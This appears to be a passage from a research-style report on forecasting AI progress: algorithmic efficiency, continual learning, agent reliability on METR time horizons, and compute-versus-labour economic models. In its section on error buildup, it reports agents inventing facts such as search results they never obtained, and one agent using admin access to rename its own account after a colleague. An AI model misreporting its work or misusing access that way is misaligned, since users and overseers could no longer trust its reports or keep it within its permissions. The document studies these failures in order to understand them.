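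Comparisons like MIRI's can exaggerate progress because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 30-fold improvement in algorithms because the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation mostly reduces the compute needed to match existing models, and does much less to help the leading developer surpass them. Distillation cannot fully explain the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

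### Removing one innovation at a time

All of these estimates compare models that differ in many ways at once. An ablation experiment isolates a single innovation by removing it, retraining the model, and measuring how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations of several of the best-known innovations of 2012 to 2023, a period in which Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold total gain.

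The individual gains were small. Better ways to adjust a network's numbers during training, keep its signals within a stable range, or record word order each improved training efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. But the innovations overlapped, and when Gundlach and colleagues combined them in one model, they improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes the team could not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times less than 22,000.

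They looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error that small runs could achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error that required larger runs. By contrast, removing the main innovations made since 2017 from a Transformer raised the compute it needed by about the same proportion at every size tested.

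A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text also saved the most compute in the largest runs. The Kaplan rule, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and named after its lead author, gave too little compute to text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, model size and the amount of text increase in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to about 10²² calculations, the scale of a notable model in 2023.

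| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small untested innovations, or an error in the extrapolation could account for the remainder. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the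 difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the total changed, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

Better data probably accounts for much of what is left. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published training method and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the 2019 method and dataset to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Adding separate effects for method and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better method helped roughly as much with old data as with new.

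These models were tiny, each trained with at most 10¹⁹ calculations. Small models benefit most from carefully chosen text because they have little room for anything else. Patel and Han also argue that much research on methods was meant mainly to keep very large training runs from breaking down, rather than to save compute, and that experiments with small models don't measure this benefit.

### What slower compute growth would do to algorithms

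Suppose a developer adopts a modern Transformer and never improves it, but increases its training compute about fourfold every year. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, its efficiency would still grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who saw only the comparison with the LSTM might conclude that researchers were steadily making new discoveries.

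These figures imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute growth slowed from 4.1-fold to twofold a year, this part of algorithmic progress would slow from 63% to about 27% a year. Effective compute would then take two and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with 1.2 years at the old rate of compute growth. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving by 63% a year would expect it to take about two years.

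A shortage of compute could also make new methods harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past innovations, which found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small tests but fail in large ones. A developer short of compute might also drop a method like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, if it looked unimpressive in a small test.

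It is uncertain how far this applies today. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If most recent gains come from data, they might continue through a compute slowdown. Still, a forecast is probably too optimistic if it assumes that compute growth slows while algorithms keep improving at the old rate. The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that put a one-month horizon in 2033 avoids this problem by tying algorithmic progress to compute.

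### Reasoning models as a change of method

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are the largest change of method since 2023. In a piece listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Arden Berg judged them as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, roughly equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. If algorithmic progress is normally equivalent to tripling compute each year, that is about two years of progress at once, although reasoning models also cost much more to run.

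In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities were improving faster than before. It used four measures: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to results up to a certain date and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress since 2023 had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

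This affects how a forecaster should extend the trend. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and then continued at the new pace, whereas a curve that keeps bending upwards implies that doubling times will keep shrinking. The data don't show which is right, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well. They also don't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time as they introduced written reasoning.

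WeirdML may be the exception because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

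Another way to measure how much progress depends on written reasoning is to test models without it. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer easy maths problems immediately, with no chain of thought (CoT), and estimated a 50% time horizon using METR's method. If this horizon grew as fast as the ordinary one, the underlying models would be improving at the same rate as their use of written reasoning. If it grew more slowly, the difference would suggest how much of the trend depends on reasoning at length. Greenblatt wanted to gauge how much hidden reasoning a model could do, and a horizon for maths problems is not directly comparable with one for software. It is also weak evidence about long tasks, where an agent has to act, observe the result and change its plan.

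### The case that an ability is missing

Some people think current methods lack an ability that more compute will not supply, usually continual learning, which means retaining what one learns on the job. Data efficiency (learning from few examples) and generalisation to situations unlike the training material are closely related. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever expects 2026 to begin a new "age of research" after five years in which scaling drove progress.

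Their best argument is that AI models train on far more data than people take in. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many.

Larger models learn more from each token, but this can help only so much under the formula that Ho and colleagues started from. In that formula, a model's size and its data each contribute a separate part of the error, and the two parts are about equal in an efficiently trained model. An infinitely large model would have no error from its size, so the error from data could double without making the model worse overall. The error from data is roughly proportional to 1/D^0.3, where D is the amount of data, so allowing twice the error reduces the data needed to about a tenth. Unlimited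 size would therefore reduce a gap of 100,000-fold or more by only a factor of about ten.

This is a strong argument against relying on size alone, but the limit applies to one way of training. Mandal, Berman and colleagues cut the amount of text needed by a factor of 12.9 by combining many copies of a model. Their result suggests that new methods can get past the limit, but nearly all of the gap remains.

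Some people reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is too small to hold that much learned knowledge, though it could hold a good method for learning.

Patel accepts that inefficient learning may not matter for common office work, because a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. But this works only if the model can practise in bulk. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel uses this to explain why models have been slower to learn to operate websites than to program, even though success is easy to check in both. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon will block a thousand agents sent through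 its checkout, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times.

AI companies are betting that models will learn what they need within a session, using text they can still see. Storing that text takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes per token, so a million-token session takes 320 gigabytes. Patel thinks the lasting solution is to transfer the lessons of a session into the model itself. One candidate, on-policy self-distillation, trains the original model to match the predictions of a copy that can still see the whole session. The companies also hope to build automated AI researchers that will solve the problem, which is close to what Forethought expects.

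### Results from 2026

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether AI systems improve with experience. In one of their six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system again with its memory wiped before every question:

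gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the remaining available points that a system picks up through experience, so a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model had a gain of 18.2% when it kept notes instead, and a more elaborate memory system that cost more than any other reached only 8.6%. Systems often stuck with early mistakes despite evidence against them.

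This supports Patel's view that current systems learn poorly on the job. It also gives the companies some encouragement, because the method they are counting on, keeping more text in view, did best. The test is better designed than most. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many memory tests supply a history and then ask about it, which shows whether a system remembers but usually not whether it has learned to do anything new. In a separate test, reported in *Leaderboard & Analysis*, the best learning method also had partial success, closing about 45% of the gap between having no stored skills and using skills written by people.

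Evidence from later in the year is less favourable to the sceptics. Asawa and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of how well a system picks up skills within an unfamiliar environment. At launch, leading models scored under 1% and people could solve every environment, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Learning within a session has clearly improved fast without the breakthrough Patel describes. However, a high score does not show that a model keeps those skills after the session ends, and keeping them is the harder half of the problem.

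### What a smooth trend hides about new methods

The task-length trend since 2019 spans the introduction of the Chinchilla rule, large improvements in data, and the arrival of reasoning models. It looks like one or two straight lines on a logarithmic chart because each new method arrived before the gains from earlier ones had faded. The chart cannot show whether another method is coming. If none comes, growth in time horizons will slow only after developers have used up most of the gains from existing methods, so a shortage of new methods would not appear in the trend until it had begun to limit progress.

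A lack of continual learning might not show up in METR's trend at all. METR's agents do not carry lessons from one task to the next, and the people METR timed were also new to the work, so neither had months of experience in the same job. A model could reach a one-month horizon on such tasks and still be no more useful to a company in its second year there than in its first week. The lack of continual learning would affect the trend only if METR's tasks became so long that a model had to learn a great deal partway through to finish them.

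## Repeated-run tests of reliability

If every error is fatal and one error does not affect the chance of another, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Many people conclude from this compounding that AI systems will need extremely low error rates to complete tasks lasting weeks or months. Researchers have tested the two assumptions by having agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly and by checking their work step by step.

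### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025) gives the simplest version of the argument in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length given no fatal error so far, is the same at every point in every task. Task length is measured in human working time.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length H. A task twice as long is like two of these tasks in a row, so the agent completes it with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. For a task three times as long, the probability is 12.5%. In general:

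probability of success = 2^(−t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with H as the half-life. Rearranging it gives the longest task that the agent can complete with probability p:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, since log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32. Its 99% horizon is only about 14 minutes, since log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145. That is about six doublings short of 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, the best agents would reach 99% success on 16-hour tasks about two years after they reached 50%.

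Ord found that this formula, with one adjustable number, fits METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative that fits about as well, in which a task's length works like a chess player's rating. Under this model, a long task is like one strong opponent instead of a series of weak ones, and there is no reason to think that its difficulty comes from accumulated errors.

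### Tasks of equal length, unequal difficulty

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the measured one was 15. The difference is within the measurement error for a single agent, but it suggests that agents fail at short tasks more often than the constant-hazard model predicts.

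The discrepancy is much larger in repeated attempts at the same task. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. With one uniform hazard rate, all six attempts would have had the same result on only 3% to 7% of these tasks.

GPT-5 therefore found some tasks much harder than others of the same length. When researchers average such tasks together, the hazard rate can seem to fall during a task even if it never does. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour:

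| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from one constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The average falls more slowly than it would under a single constant hazard rate, because almost all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

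### Later estimates of the hazard rate

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when risk changes over time:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI system, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for the people METR had timed. People succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, while a constant hazard rate would predict less than 1% for the 12-hour tasks. People may be better than AI systems at recovering from mistakes, or the pattern may just come from combining results from people of different ability.

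Because of these results, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like these cannot show that the hazard rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves with a constant or rising hazard rate.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 4-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at an equally demanding 8-hour task. If two successes are more likely than that, the hazard rate rises during the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that two successes were typically about as likely as one success on a task only 1.6 times as long, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5. Zhao also cites Merlet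 Echavarría's calculation that the ordinary horizon is about 2.4 times the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times that length.

This is weak evidence for a rising hazard rate. None of Zhao's main analyses supported a falling rate, but the evidence for a rising one disappeared for all ten of the strongest models on the January 2026 suite when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments suggest that this can be wrong.

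### 80% and 99% horizons

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three curves imply similar task lengths at moderate success rates but very different ones at 99%. The logistic column uses a slope at which the odds of success double each time the task length halves.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard rate | Logistic curve | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
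| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 seconds |

Using the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted seven others better, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The choice matters a great deal to forecasters because, with a four-month doubling time, the Weibull curve in the table implies that models reach 99% success on tasks of a given length almost three and a half years after they reach 50%, compared with about two years under a constant hazard rate.

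METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, whereas the January 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total. Even 300 would leave considerable uncertainty, because an agent with a true success rate of 98% would have about a 15% chance of failing three or fewer and so appearing to meet the 99% standard. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or unfair. If 2% were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero.

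METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is reasonable but untested, and the 80% horizon is less independent evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both figures from the same two-parameter curve. Results on very long or very short tasks can therefore move the 80% horizon. In Barry's analysis for METR, ignoring Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks lowered its 50% horizon but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

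Moss's argument that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long is also weaker now. METR staff replied that their curve already largely averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's figures as applying to a task of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a separate model that allowed for differences between tasks, and got 80% horizons for leading AI models about twice as long as METR's. The 80% horizon is probably uncertain by at least a factor of two.

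### How errors build up during a run

Compounding also magnifies improvements, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If every step must be right, an agent with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 34 steps. Raising accuracy to 99% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it roughly doubles that length to 69 steps. At 99.9%, the agent has an even chance of completing 693.

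Sinha and colleagues measured how well models carry out a long plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of numbers and had them keep a running total, looking up each number before adding it, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on.

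To find out why, they planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. The model was more likely to make another mistake when the record contained more of them. Using a larger model did not remove this effect, but letting the model reason before each answer greatly reduced it. An early error can therefore lead to later ones, which makes long runs less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

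Zhao found that a task's length can also make its early steps harder. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations. It got all 24 steps of a chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Because these are small models doing arithmetic, it is uncertain how much the effect matters for leading agents doing software work.

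In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The agents worked on more realistic tasks, mostly research questions that required searching the web or writing code. On the main set of tasks, the error that led to failure typically occurred when the run was 18% complete. Most of these errors were bad decisions or invented facts, such as a reported search result that the agent had never obtained.

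In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but agents usually ignored it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, then got stuck again in a slightly different way.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, although checking whom it had messaged would have been enough to catch the mistake.

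The study included only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents make errors and recover. A language model did the labelling, with no human check of its accuracy beyond comparisons with existing labels. Some failures also had little to do with the agents' judgement. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one dataset, a content filter crashed the program coordinating the agents, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

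### Checking, retrying and recovery

The compounding argument is strongest when nobody can detect or undo an error. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, but a test catches 90% of errors and lets the agent redo the step once. About 0.11% of steps then remain wrong, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 640 steps instead of 69. Programmers and AI agents both benefit in this way from running tests as they work, which is one reason agents can complete software tasks with hundreds of steps.

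This works only if the check supplies information the agent did not already have. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably help without outside evidence, such as a test result. Wang and colleagues judged that a separate checker reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have found the error in 74% of the failed runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a checker, so the figure is better evidence of where to look for improvements than of how large they would be.

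Restarting an agent from an earlier point helps if its work up to that point is known to be correct. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the right value at step 24 and asked for the next 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell to that of a short task. In real work, someone has to verify the intermediate result, which can be difficult. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were at fault, so the restarted agent would have made the same mistake.

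Retrying a whole task has a similar weakness. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. But suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. This is roughly how GPT-5 performed near its horizon. Three attempts would then produce at least one success on 62.5% of tasks, and unlimited attempts on no more than 67%. The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A test can check this for many programs, but an expert might need hours to pick the best of three research reports.

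### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A rising 50% horizon is good evidence that agents are making fewer fatal errors or recovering from more of them. If that improvement stopped, the horizon would stop growing too, so a limit on this kind of reliability would show up in the task-length trend once it began to hold agents back.

Users cannot tell from the 50% horizon which tasks are safe to delegate. Kwa, writing for METR, warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks near its horizon is useful to someone who can learn which half, but an agent with the same horizon that could fail unpredictably on any of them needs constant checking. Halving how often a person has to step in may not halve their work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

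A floor on the error rate would barely affect the trend in 50% horizons. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon develops a fault that ruins a random 2% of its attempts, whatever the length of the task. Its 50% horizon falls only to about 15.4 hours on the logistic curve used above, but its 99% horizon disappears because it can no longer complete even the shortest task 99% of the time. If developers could not remove such a fault, the 50% horizon could keep doubling every four months while agents remained unfit for any job that requires 99% reliability and has no easy way to check the result.

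## Economic models that link compute and research to task length

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons may also grow half as fast, or AI systems that do research may make up the difference. Economists and forecasters have built models of both possibilities. The models differ mainly in how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, and nobody has yet measured this well.

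### Why horizon growth would follow compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. They then take a standard economic model of how research produces ideas and use experimental compute, E, as its only input:

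yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

If λ and β are equal and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms also improve fourfold a year. If experimental compute then starts growing only twofold a year, ideas at first keep getting harder to find at the old pace, so algorithmic progress slows until it is also twofold a year. Whitfill and colleagues expect half of this adjustment to take only months.

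If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two assumptions combine into one equation:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so compute that doubles every year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples every year. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

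Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take 0.95 for λ/β from an earlier study of OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37% if algorithms do not change. If experimental compute also doubles and algorithms have time to improve as a result, the horizon lengthens by about 85%.

If the task horizon doubles every four months, going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 8 months. If compute growth halves and the doubling time becomes eight months, it takes about 16 months.

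### The test on two model families

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

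If γ is constant, log horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses the extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

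Some flattening remained. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and the forecast delays from a compute slowdown became much longer. The delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years under a constant γ to seven years.

The test supports only the link between training compute and horizon. The algorithms within each family were the same, so the test can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the more disputed half of the model.

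### The delay forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending projections into compute by assuming that the computation a dollar buys would keep increasing at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows, which delays their forecast for one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies.

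The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is further behind, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after compute slows. Any distant milestone is delayed more for the same reason. A slowdown in 2028 barely affects a horizon that models reach that year, but it slows every later doubling.

The dates now look too late, because they rest on the long-run doubling time of about seven months and horizons have since grown much faster. The theory also doesn't explain this speed-up. The rate of horizon growth has nearly doubled since 2024, and according to the equation, that should have required the rate of compute growth to nearly double too. But the training compute of leading models has grown at much the same pace since 2020. Something other than total compute must have changed, and the obvious candidate is the shift towards reinforcement learning.

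The model leaves out several things that could weaken the link between compute and horizons, though these omissions mostly affect timing. It assumes that developers divide compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Final training runs use only a small part of OpenAI's research and development compute, so moving more of it into training could raise horizons for a while even if the total stopped growing. The model also leaves out the months between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them.

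Leaving out research labour is more serious, because it rules out from the start any acceleration driven by AI systems doing research. Whitfill and colleagues tested adding human researchers as a second input. With a weight of 67% on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That is a small change because human staff grow slowly, but AI labour might grow faster. Under the same equation and numbers, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire that fast, but one whose AI systems did research might keep the horizon on trend if extra labour is as useful as the equation assumes.

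### Replacing compute with research labour

The potential supply of AI labour is very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as current ones, and that OpenAI used all of its inference compute for research.

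Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the shortage of compute for experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that a huge increase in research labour would make progress accelerate. Twenty million researchers sharing the chips that 3,000 people use today would spend most of their time waiting for results. They could, however, plan experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early, and find ways to learn the same thing from smaller runs.

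The elasticity of substitution summarises how well one input can replace another. Economists usually put it into a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = [w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour, w is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs.

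| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.87 | 2.9× | 6.8× | About 100× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 means that compute eventually becomes a hard limit, however much labour a company has. The further the elasticity is below 1, the sooner this limit matters. At 0.5, ten times the labour brings output close to its ceiling. At 0.87, the ceiling is so high that a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about two thirds as much as it would at an elasticity of 1.

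### Estimates from company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' past choices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

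The baseline calculation produced an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. A second calculation accounted for the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models, since methods that work in small models can fail in large ones. It measured research compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the leading models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

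The same history can imply different elasticities of substitution between compute and researchers, depending on whether compute is measured in raw units or in full-size experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. Measured in raw compute, the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs have also become 100 times bigger. Each full-size experiment is then ten times more expensive relative to wages, but the company can still afford as many per researcher as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

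The data can't settle which description is right, partly because companies do not publish the most important number, their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute. The exact fraction does not affect the estimates, but assuming that it stayed constant does. A constant fraction means that a company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

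The higher estimate is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Compute can become a hard limit only if the elasticity is below 1, as it is in the last case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. A forecaster should therefore treat the elasticity as unknown, and be suspicious of any forecast that changes greatly when the elasticity moves from 0.8 to 1.2.

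### How timelines models feed AI labour back into research

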